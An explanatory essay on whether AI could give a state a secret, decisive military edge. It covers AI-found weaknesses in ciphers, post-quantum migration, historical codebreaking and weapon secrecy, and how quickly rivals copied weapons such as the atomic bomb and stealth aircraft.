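AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, protects most stored data and internet traffic. Sender and receiver share a secret key, and the cipher uses it to scramble each block of data in repeated rounds, ten if the key is 128 bits long. A key of that length has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. People trust AES because many experts have looked for one since the 1990s and failed to find it.

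RSA is a public-key cipher that relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In a toy version with the primes 3 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver uses the secret exponent 7 to compute 31⁷ and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which returns 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret exponent. RSA-2048 uses a product 617 digits long.

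Lattice ciphers hide a secret in equations with small errors. School algebra solves 3x + 5y = 21 and 2x + y = 7, giving x = 2 and y = 3. A lattice cipher can involve hundreds of unknowns, with every right-hand side slightly wrong and numbers that start again from zero after 3,328, as hours do on a clock. No known method solves such problems quickly, even on a quantum computer. The equations in the most widely used lattice standards follow a regular pattern, which keeps keys small but gives attackers more to exploit. Even so, agreeing on a key with one such standard requires exchanging 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve scheme, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025).

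A candidate standard can fail without warning, as SIKE did. It was one of the schemes competing to replace RSA and relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two elliptic curves. Researchers had studied the underlying idea since 2011. In July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition. Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

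Their attack used a theorem from 1997, which had been public for 25 years before anyone applied it to SIKE. AI might find more connections like this. An agency that found the SIKE attack first could have kept it secret, but it would have had few SIKE messages to read. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established cipher, so an attacker would have had to break both.

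### AI against the mathematics

AI has already weakened some cryptographic schemes, though none of the published results breaks a current standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found, each for about $100,000 in computing. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry that cut the estimated cost of breaking HAWK's smallest key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST competition.

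The second attack was on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. The model made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted with the victim's key. At a billion a second, collecting them would take more than a quadrillion years.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) shows why the remaining three rounds matter so much. The best attacks it cites take roughly 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds of AES, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. An 800-fold gain is about 2¹⁰, much less than the increase in steps from one extra round.

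Fluri and colleagues tested five AI models on 191 cryptographic schemes. The models broke 65 to 86 percent of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Of the other 142, they broke 6 to 12 at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of one of these schemes. The success rate on the 49 schemes may partly reflect memory of published attacks, although some models found different attacks. Most of the 142 schemes had lost early in competitions and received little expert attention. A country that relies on an obscure cipher therefore has more reason to worry than one that uses AES.

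China can do similar work. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Tsinghua University, reported 13 practical results against reduced versions of AES and of Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard for making digital fingerprints of data. One result solved a public challenge that had stood for fifteen years. It found two messages with the same fingerprint after six rounds, compared with the 24 that SHA-3 uses. Running the AI models for all 13 results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that carried out the attacks, and some of the models were free to download. The paper prints the matching messages, so anyone can check the results.

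AI has also made attacks on older RSA keys cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that the agents had worked with cryptographers on two improvements. According to the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), forging a signature became 1,600 times cheaper, but only when the attacker controls at least about half of the block of data to be signed. Factoring many 1,024-bit keys together became about 30 times cheaper for each additional key. Neither result threatens 2,048-bit keys.

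Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports. The best public method for factoring a large number n takes time roughly proportional to

exp[1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)]

By this formula, RSA-2048 requires about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. Faster processors won't close that gap soon, but a better algorithm might. An algorithm that lowered the constant from 1.923 to about 1.35 would make RSA-2048 as easy to factor as RSA-896 is now, though nobody knows whether one exists.

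In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that the actual discovery was a theoretical quantum attack on problems behind two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

The new method overtakes older attacks only at sizes far beyond those in use. An independent panel examined it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The method gains most as the blocks in a lattice grow, but the two standards increase security by adding more blocks of the same size. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers. The Block's *'A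 complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company still called the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices might have weaknesses. Three accompanying papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

An agency that had broken RSA-2048 would not announce it, so public records can't rule out a secret break. They do show that researchers who publish their work are using capable AI to look for the same kind of break, which makes a long secret lead harder to keep. But verification slows these researchers more than it slows spies. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES result, while a codebreaker with a practical attack can check it at once by seeing whether the output is readable.

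### Flaws in software and secrets in public data

A codebreaker can exploit errors in encryption software without breaking the underlying mathematics. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an error in OpenSSL, a program that protected a large share of websites. For the two years before that, anyone who knew of the error could have read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers very rarely go after the cryptography itself, even when it is bad.

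AI is already good at finding such errors. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that many programs use for encryption. DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, concluded a contest in 2025 in which AI systems found 77 percent of the flaws that organizers had planted in widely used software, at an average cost of about $150 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

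Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever gains such a capability first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". That country could repair its own systems before others attacked them, or plant hidden access in an enemy's. But both sides often use the same software. Repairing a flaw in a shared open-source program lets everyone study the repair, while keeping the flaw secret leaves the leader's own companies and government offices exposed.

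AI can also infer secrets without decrypting anything. In 2018, an analyst noticed that the fitness app Strava's public map of its users' exercise routes outlined military bases in Afghanistan and Syria. An AI could combine millions of such traces with satellite images, shipping records, job advertisements and procurement notices. Pruet and colleagues write that some AI systems can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

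Changing a cipher does not protect against this kind of inference. But an inference is less certain than the text of an order, and the target can plant false clues. Rivals can also analyze much of the same data, so a country with a free press and public budgets may reveal more to them than it learns about them.

### Old messages and new ciphers

An agency can record encrypted messages today and read them whenever it finds a way to break the cipher. Replacing the cipher protects future messages but not those already copied.

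The United States exploited this against the Soviet Union in a project called Venona. Soviet diplomats and spies used one-time pads, lists of random numbers that the sender adds to a message and both sides then destroy. During World War II, Soviet clerks printed tens of thousands of pages twice. American codebreakers noticed the repetitions and, from 1946, read parts of wartime messages that exposed Soviet agents. A Soviet spy among the American linguists warned Moscow, and the Soviets changed many of their cipher systems in 1948. But they couldn't take back the messages the Americans had already intercepted, which the Americans kept working on until 1980.

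The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the cipher, and z the years until an enemy can break it. Some secrets are exposed if

x + y > z

If messages must stay secret for 25 years and replacing their encryption takes nine years, a break at any time in the next 34 years exposes some of them.

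Governments are replacing RSA and elliptic-curve ciphers mainly because a large quantum computer could break both with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) traces estimates of the machine needed to break RSA-2048 from 20 million quantum bits (qubits) in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and 22,593 in 2026. The estimates assume different kinds of hardware, so the drop isn't a thousandfold improvement in one machine. The latest estimate is from Alice & Bob, a company that sells the approach, and it assumes that each qubit avoids one type of error for a hundred years. The company has achieved 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If each qubit avoided that error for about an hour, the machine would need 45,000 qubits.

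Nobody has built either machine, and building one would be a large engineering project. An improvement to the algorithm would be easier to hide and could reduce the size of the machine needed. Infosecurity Magazine describes a November 2026 paper that used AI to make the theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient.

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the current US federal deadlines:

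- By the end of 2030, the most important systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys.
- By the end of 2031, those systems must also use post-quantum digital signatures.
- By 2035, the remaining systems should follow, depending on risk and on what products are available.

It makes sense to replace key agreement first, because a future break could expose old recordings, while a signature that a computer has already checked is mostly safe from later forgery. By 2025, post-quantum encryption protected over 35 percent of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the NSA and companies including Amazon and Apple urged a fast transition after the lattice findings.

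The new standards may have weaknesses too, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids, which combine ciphers based on different mathematics. If each of two ciphers has an independent 10 percent chance of being secretly broken, the chance that both are broken is 1 percent. A general advance in AI mathematics could make these failures less independent, but an attacker would still have to break both ciphers. The group also wants systems that can switch ciphers quickly. A browser can switch through a software update, but a satellite or an old radio may need new hardware.

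One-time pads avoid the problem altogether. If the pad is truly random, as long as the message, kept secret, and never reused, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no algorithm can tell which is right. The drawback is that someone has to carry the pads to both ends. But a one-terabyte drive can hold enough random characters for about 500 million pages, so a government can protect its most important orders this way. It can also deliver AES keys by courier, which would keep messages encrypted with them safe even if someone broke RSA.

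### The cost of using a secret

Every action based on decrypted messages may make the enemy suspicious. If each use has a 5 percent chance of revealing the source, the chance that it stays secret through 14 uses is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent. A government can save the source for a crisis, but it gains little in the meantime, and the enemy may change ciphers for unrelated reasons before then.

Some governments have accepted the risk for decades. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to dozens of countries. In 1986, President Reagan publicly cited Libyan messages as proof that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. His remarks made Iran, another customer, suspicious, and in 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen. The operation survived, but it did little against the most important rivals,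 the Soviet Union and China, because they had never bought the machines.

Defensive measures can also reveal a breakthrough. A government that secretly broke RSA would want to stop using it to protect its own secrets. In 2015, the NSA unexpectedly announced plans to switch to post-quantum ciphers, and cryptographers began to speculate about what it knew. An announcement like that could lead rivals to change their ciphers even if they never discovered the attack.

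Keeping the knowledge within a small group is difficult too. Anthropic shared its lattice findings with several outside cryptographers on November 16, 2026, and the findings began to leak before the end of the month. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, the company had also presented them at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An intelligence agency can vet its staff and punish leaks, as Bletchley did, so it could probably keep such a secret much longer.

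Even a break the enemy never discovered would have limited value against nuclear forces. Ultra helped sink U-boats partly because their commanders reported their positions by radio. A missile submarine on patrol receives messages but almost never transmits. A codebreaker might learn its repair schedule or departure date from messages on shore, which would narrow the search, but sensors would still have to find it. The order to fire is short enough to protect with codes the crew took aboard before sailing.

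## Can a new weapon be kept secret until it is used?

The Allies were able to hide their codebreaking throughout the Second World War partly because reading a message leaves nothing behind for the enemy to examine. A new weapon is harder to hide because people have to test, build and store it, and the enemy may find the pieces once it is fired. Even so, new weapons, including some that were never secret, have often caught armies unprepared.

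### Surprise with and without secrecy

*Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) retells a case that the strategist Michael Handel studied in *Technological Surprise in War* (1987). In 1941, German troops in North Africa turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun on British tanks. The British collected so little information about these battles that they did not know for several months what was hitting them. They had excellent anti-aircraft guns of their own, but regimental custom kept them from trying them against tanks.

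In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011) cites the Israeli scholar Efraim Kam, who distinguishes between a defender who doesn't know a device exists and one who knows about it but misjudges what it can do in larger numbers or when used differently. Kam's example of an unknown device is the torpedo that Japanese aircraft dropped at Pearl Harbor, where the water is only about 40 feet deep and an ordinary aerial torpedo would have hit the bottom. Military Strategy Magazine notes that the Japanese solved the problem with a few wooden fins, a change too small for outsiders to notice.

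The proximity fuze, which made shells explode near their targets, was a much larger secret. The Germans might have recovered a dud that fell on land, copied its fuze and used the copies against Allied bombers. Allied commanders therefore at first allowed the fuze to be used only over the sea, where duds sank. In 1944 they let gunners in southern England fire it at V-1 flying bombs, because those duds fell on friendly soil. Artillery in Europe did not use it against ground troops until the German offensive in the Ardennes that December, almost two years after its first success at sea. The fuze stayed secret from Germany, but soldiers on land had to do without a very effective weapon while factories made it by the million. Also in December 1944, the American engineer Julius Rosenberg gave a complete fuze to the intelligence service of an ally, the Soviet Union.

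Israel knew about the missiles that surprised it in October 1973. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile that a soldier could steer by wire to a target up to 3 km away. Israeli tank crews had faced it before, but they did not expect Egypt to mass so many among its infantry. Israel also knew that Egypt and Syria had the SA-6, a mobile anti-aircraft missile, but did not know enough about its radar to jam it. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, most of them to missiles and guns on the ground. The US National Academies list help from a more advanced patron as one way an adversary can field a technology sooner than expected, and Egypt and Syria had such a patron in the Soviet Union.

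Experts sometimes reject an accurate report of a new weapon. Japan's ship-launched Type 93 torpedo burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of air. At nearly 50 knots it could travel about 20 km, more than three times as far as an American destroyer's torpedo at a similar speed. The US naval attaché in Tokyo passed on a report of it in 1940, but ordnance specialists at home dismissed the report because British and American engineers had tried oxygen and given it up as too dangerous. In November 1942, Japanese destroyers used the torpedo to sink one American cruiser and cripple three others off Guadalcanal. The American admiral blamed submarines because he thought the destroyers were out of torpedo range.

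American policymakers made a similar mistake about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek when they assumed that China couldn't build a competitive model without the most advanced chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, say that DeepSeek's R1 model shocked policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had followed the company's field in papers and patents. A government could dismiss news of an AI-designed weapon in the same way. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that a real breakthrough is hard to tell from an error when it first appears, and that many announced breakthroughs turn out to be hype.

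### What gives a program away

Langan Riekhof and Lin think that papers, patents and commercial activity give ample warning of most new technologies, and that the hard part is picking out the few that matter. Secret weapons programs give fewer signs, but they have nearly always given some. AI could remove some of the signs governments have relied on.

| Sign | Past example | Could AI remove it? |
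|---|---|---|
| Publication, or a sudden silence | In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin | Largely, because AI researchers have no record of publishing to interrupt |
| Absent scientists | Leading physicists left their universities for Los Alamos | Largely, if a few people can direct the work |
| Spies and informers | In 1939 an anonymous German scientist sent the British a description of new German weapons | Partly, because fewer people would know, but thieves can copy computer files |
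| Purchases | Western intelligence followed Soviet orders for the pure calcium used in making uranium metal | Partly, because a laboratory would buy less but a factory would need the same materials |
| Tests | In June 1944 a German V-2 test rocket came down in Sweden, and the British examined the wreckage | Partly, if simulation replaces some of the tests |
| Construction | In 2021 independent analysts found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite images | No |

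Needing fewer people could make a secret much easier to keep. Suppose 1,000 people understand a secret, and each has one chance in 10,000 of giving it away in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that the secret lasts five years is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61 percent. With 50 people, it is 97.5 percent. AI that did the work of the other 950 would remove most of the danger from spies and careless talk, at least until the program needed engineers and factory workers.

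### Discovery inside a data center

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI ask whether AI will make significant discoveries possible in a data center "with minimal observability". They write that science has always needed people, which gave countries some view of what their rivals were doing. If that need disappears, the traditional warning signs will fade, though new ones may replace them.

A large data center is easy to find, because it draws as much power as a city and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output a country can sustain at a given quality, and how quickly it could redirect that computing in a national emergency. These measures would help a rival estimate how much research the leader could do, but would not show whether the computers were designing drugs or searching for submarines in old sonar recordings.

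An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares this problem with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that caught radioactive dust from the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. The essay argues that nothing like those filters will reveal a rival's first superintelligence, and that governments may recognize it only gradually. But a government that fails to detect the AI can still avoid surprise by detecting the weapon.

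Hardware remains visible because building, testing and operating it produces physical signs that others can detect. Infrared satellites built to warn of missile attacks also detect the heat of test launches. A country that tests a long-range missile over the ocean normally warns ships and aircraft to keep clear, and the missile may send back radio data that others can record. Anything in orbit reflects sunlight and radar. A factory needs roads, power lines and workers who commute. AI might reduce the number of test flights but not eliminate them, and the number of weapons a country has to build would still depend on the size of the enemy's forces.

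The F-117 stealth aircraft shows how much secrecy is possible. For five years after it entered service, the US Air Force hid it by building only a few dozen, basing them at a remote airfield in Nevada and flying them at night. Outsiders still guessed that it existed. By 1986 a toy company was selling a plastic model of an American stealth fighter, though its shape was wrong. The Air Force acknowledged the aircraft in 1988, a year before it first flew in combat. The Pentagon had protected the details of the design, which an enemy most needed, better than the aircraft's existence.

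Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Before its war with Prussia in 1870, France kept the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secret that few soldiers trained with it. Many commanders then placed it far back with the artillery, where it did little damage. Both owners and enemies misjudge weapons that nobody has used. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* examines four Russian weapons that first saw combat in Ukraine, including two hypersonic missiles and a glide bomb. Expectations had been wrong about all four, too high for some and too low for others. A government that hides an AI-designed weapon from outside critics loses one way of finding out that it doesn't work.

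### Rivals who find it themselves

The leader in a technology can guard every file and still lose a secret because someone else makes the same discovery. By the late 1930s at least eight countries were developing radar, largely without knowing of one another's work. Britain and Germany then both found that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would confuse it. Each feared that the other would copy the idea, though both already had it, so neither used it until British bombers dropped foil over Hamburg in July 1943.

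The matching proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that AI could make such coincidences more common. Military researchers in different countries would also ask their models similar questions, such as how to detect a quiet submarine. Pruet and colleagues distinguish facts about the physical world from human secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan. A capable enough person or AI can work out a trick of physics or an algorithm without stealing a blueprint.

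Suppose four rival groups would each need ten years on average to make a discovery without AI. If they work independently and each has a constant chance of success, the probability that none of them makes the discovery within a year is e^(−4/10), or about 67 percent. If AI makes all four groups ten times faster, that probability falls to e^(−4), or about 2 percent. Faster research therefore helps the leader keep a secret only if its rivals don't speed up too.

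Theft could give rivals a share of the leader's advantage. An AI company most needs to protect its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in about 22 hours. A thief would need powerful computers to run the model and would still have to ask it the right questions. But a spy inside the network might also find the leader's own questions and the answers.

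Rediscovery takes longer when the leader has data that others lack, such as recordings from its own sonar or the results of old nuclear tests. A rival may also have an idea without seeing its military value, as the Soviet Union did with Ufimtsev's work on radar. Independent discovery makes permanent secrecy unlikely, but a leader that needs a year or two of secrecy could still get it.

### Hiding a weapon or showing it

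A secret weapon can help win a battle, but it can't deter an attack, because the enemy doesn't know about it. Handel, as Finkel summarizes him, distinguished two ways of deceiving an enemy about military strength. Israel concealed its abilities before the 1967 war so that its enemies would underrate them, while Hitler and Mussolini exaggerated theirs in the 1930s to frighten other countries. A government that wants to dictate terms also has to frighten others. According to a December 2024 report republished by The Republic of Agora, states increasingly reveal disruptive capabilities to gain an advantage.

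A rival starts responding to a weapon once it is revealed, and the easier the response, the more the weapon's owner loses by revealing it. In 1943 the Allies began dropping the Mk-24, a torpedo that homed in on the noise of a submarine. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Magnetic Mine*, it sank nearly 20 percent of its targets and damaged another 9 percent, compared with 9 percent for depth charges. A submarine could have escaped by switching off its motors, but captains who thought they faced depth charges dived at full power. One accurate warning to U-boat captains could have made the torpedo almost useless, but the Allies kept it secret until the end of the war.

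The breakthroughs that are easiest to hide are among the hardest to use as threats, because a threat alerts the rival, who can then respond. A secret codebreaking method can lose its value once it is revealed, since the target can change its ciphers. A new way to find submarines would lose some of its value if the rival moved its patrols closer to home, though the rival would then have fewer places to hide them. A missile shield loses little value when its owner announces it, because a rival would have seen the interceptors anyway.

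A leader that reveals a weapon must also convince its rival that the weapon works. Finkel cites another Israeli writer, Hecht, who notes that technological deception can aim to make an enemy believe in a technology the deceiver doesn't have. Soviet boasting about missiles in the late 1950s was partly a bluff of this kind. It helped persuade the United States to build more missiles, and the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that the Soviets should have foreseen this effect of their "military public relations". A rival that has heard such claims before will want proof, but a convincing demonstration may show its engineers what to counter.

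Secrecy also carries risks, because rivals who think the leader's data centers could be producing weapons they can't see may respond to what they imagine. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance will encourage arms races and more aggressive spying, but adds that it could also make a first strike less tempting, because no attacker could be sure of success. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to decide when to reveal a hidden capability, and warn that a state may find preventive war attractive if it thinks its opponent is about to gain an advantage.

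In 1945, American officials had to decide whether to reveal the atomic bomb before using it against Japan. Some scientists wanted to demonstrate it on an uninhabited place first. Government advisers rejected the idea, partly because a dud would have encouraged Japan to fight on and there were very few bombs. The United States revealed the weapon by destroying a city. War on the Rocks calls nuclear weapons the one exception to the rule that technological surprise is not decisive, but Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

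## How fast have rivals copied or countered new weapons?

After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A leader's advantage window is the time from when it fields a new capability until a rival has a working copy or countermeasure. The table shows how long rivals took to copy five famous weapons, with stealth aircraft counted in two ways.

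| Weapon | Leader | Rival | What the dates measure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain's *Dreadnought*, December 1906 | Germany's *Nassau*, October 1909 | Entry into service | 2.8 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | First test explosion | 4.1 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | First test of a two-stage design | 3.1 years |
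| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | US Minuteman III, 1970 | Soviet SS-18 and SS-19, about 1975 | Entry into service | About 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft of any kind | US F-117, October 1983 | China's J-20, autumn 2017 | Entry into service | About 34 years |
| Stealth fighter for air combat | US F-22, December 2005 | China's J-20, autumn 2017 | Entry into service | About 12 years |

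The nuclear rows count from tests because governments kept the first deliveries to their armed forces secret. Counting from tests matters most for the hydrogen bomb, because the American device of 1952 filled a building and no aircraft could have carried it, while the Soviets dropped theirs from a bomber in 1955. If we count the smaller Soviet bomb of August 1953, which burned some fusion fuel in a single stage, the interval falls to nine months.

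None of the intervals shows how long the rival had been working. German shipyards knew of the all-big-gun idea by 1903, three years before *Dreadnought* entered service.

When rivals quickly copy a new weapon, the country that introduced it can end up worse off than before. *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. But once Soviet engineers mastered the technique, their larger missiles could carry more warheads, which put American silos at risk. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences.

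### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet project began in early 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov and stayed small during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, to build an atomic bomb as fast as possible. The Soviets took four years to get from that decision to their first test, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to get from Roosevelt's approval to Hiroshima.

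Espionage gave the Soviets a design that worked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, had separately passed on information about implosion, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The US government's official history of the bomb project, released days after Hiroshima, also described the main ways of making fissile material, and Soviet scientists could see which had succeeded.

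Kurchatov's designers had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but Beria wanted a copy of the American one for the first test because it was known to work. They tested their own design in 1951.

Spying could not supply the Soviet atomic bomb program with uranium, pure graphite or reactors. The Soviet Union had mined little uranium before the war. In 1945 its scientists found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, said this saved about a year. His team started a small experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946. The first production reactor, in the Urals, started in June 1948, but within months corrosion forced its operators to shut it down for repairs. The program employed hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved one or two years. Much of the four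 years between the first American and Soviet tests went into building mines, reactors and chemical plants.

Most American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they lacked uranium. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later. Two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been much closer in 1944, when they warned that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years.

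### What the American monopoly achieved

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is the closest thing in history to a test of decisive advantage. The bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war the same week. It also let the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years and still promise to defend Western Europe.

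The American atomic monopoly did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. Stalin rejected the U.S. plan for international control of atomic energy, secured communist governments across Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The threat may have discouraged Stalin from attacking the planes that supplied the city.

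One reason was that the Americans had few bombs, nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Each took a trained team days to assemble, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers examined a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

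A more ruthless government might have gained more from the American nuclear monopoly, and a few American officials argued for war before the Soviets had a bomb. A country that got the bomb first and could build hundreds in its first year would also have been in a stronger position, and its lead in production would have mattered as much as its lead in discovery.

### Why stealth took decades

Stealth aircraft spread far more slowly than atomic bombs, although rivals had many ways to learn about them. The theory behind them came from a Soviet journal. Westwick (2021) reports in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the Soviets learned of the American program from the American trade press by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies. An F-117 came down in Serbia in 1999, and China obtained the wreck. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of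 data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters.

The difficulty begins with the physics of radar. The distance R at which a radar detects an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal back:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

The Pentagon wanted to cut the detection distance by a factor of ten, so engineers had to make the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, ten thousand times smaller. At that level, even a tiny flaw can greatly increase σ, and a sixteenfold increase doubles the detection distance. On the F-117, three loose screws whose heads stuck up less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil its stealth.

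Factory workers had to invent nearly as much as designers did to build stealth aircraft. Westwick describes radar-absorbing materials that changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity, and panels that had to fit more exactly than on any earlier aircraft. Lockheed and Northrop, the two companies that built stealth aircraft, put designers and production staff in the same building so that workers could say at once when a part was impossible to make. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced design group, said the Soviets could not have copied an earlier aircraft, the SR-71, from its blueprints because they couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

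The 34-year gap in the table still makes building a rival stealth aircraft look harder than it was. The Soviet Union collapsed eight years after the F-117 entered service, and Russia then had little money to build one. China started its stealth fighter program only in the late 1990s and took about twenty years to get the J-20 into service, roughly as long as the United States had taken with the F-22.

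### Money, organization and skill

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that weapons spread faster when they take less money to buy or build and require less change in how a military recruits, trains and fights. Nuclear weapons take a great deal of money but less reorganization than aircraft carriers, which also need a navy to train pilots, deck crews and escorts to work together. Few navies have operated carriers well. A country that can't afford an innovation may look for an ally that has it or counter it another way.

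In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) count Horowitz among the scholars who underestimate how hard the hardware itself is to copy. They argue that weapons have become so complex that imitators have largely lost the advantage they once had. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Five hundred components form about 125,000 possible pairs, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. The components in most pairs don't affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that do. Software also grew, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

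A country copying a weapon first needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and past experience needed to use foreign knowledge. Around 1900, civilian industry could supply much of this because the same machine tools made bicycles, sewing machines and cars. Civilian industry can't substitute for a modern submarine yard, where workers need six to eight years to approach full productivity.

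The follower also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Gilli and Gilli give the example of the United States trying to make more of a material code-named Fogbank for its old nuclear warheads, when few records remained and nearly all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million, and a foreign spy with the same records would have known even less at the start.

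But a follower can sometimes buy equipment it can't make. The Walker spy ring helped the Soviets learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Gilli and Gilli note that Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make similar ones. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union machines and controls that were precise enough.

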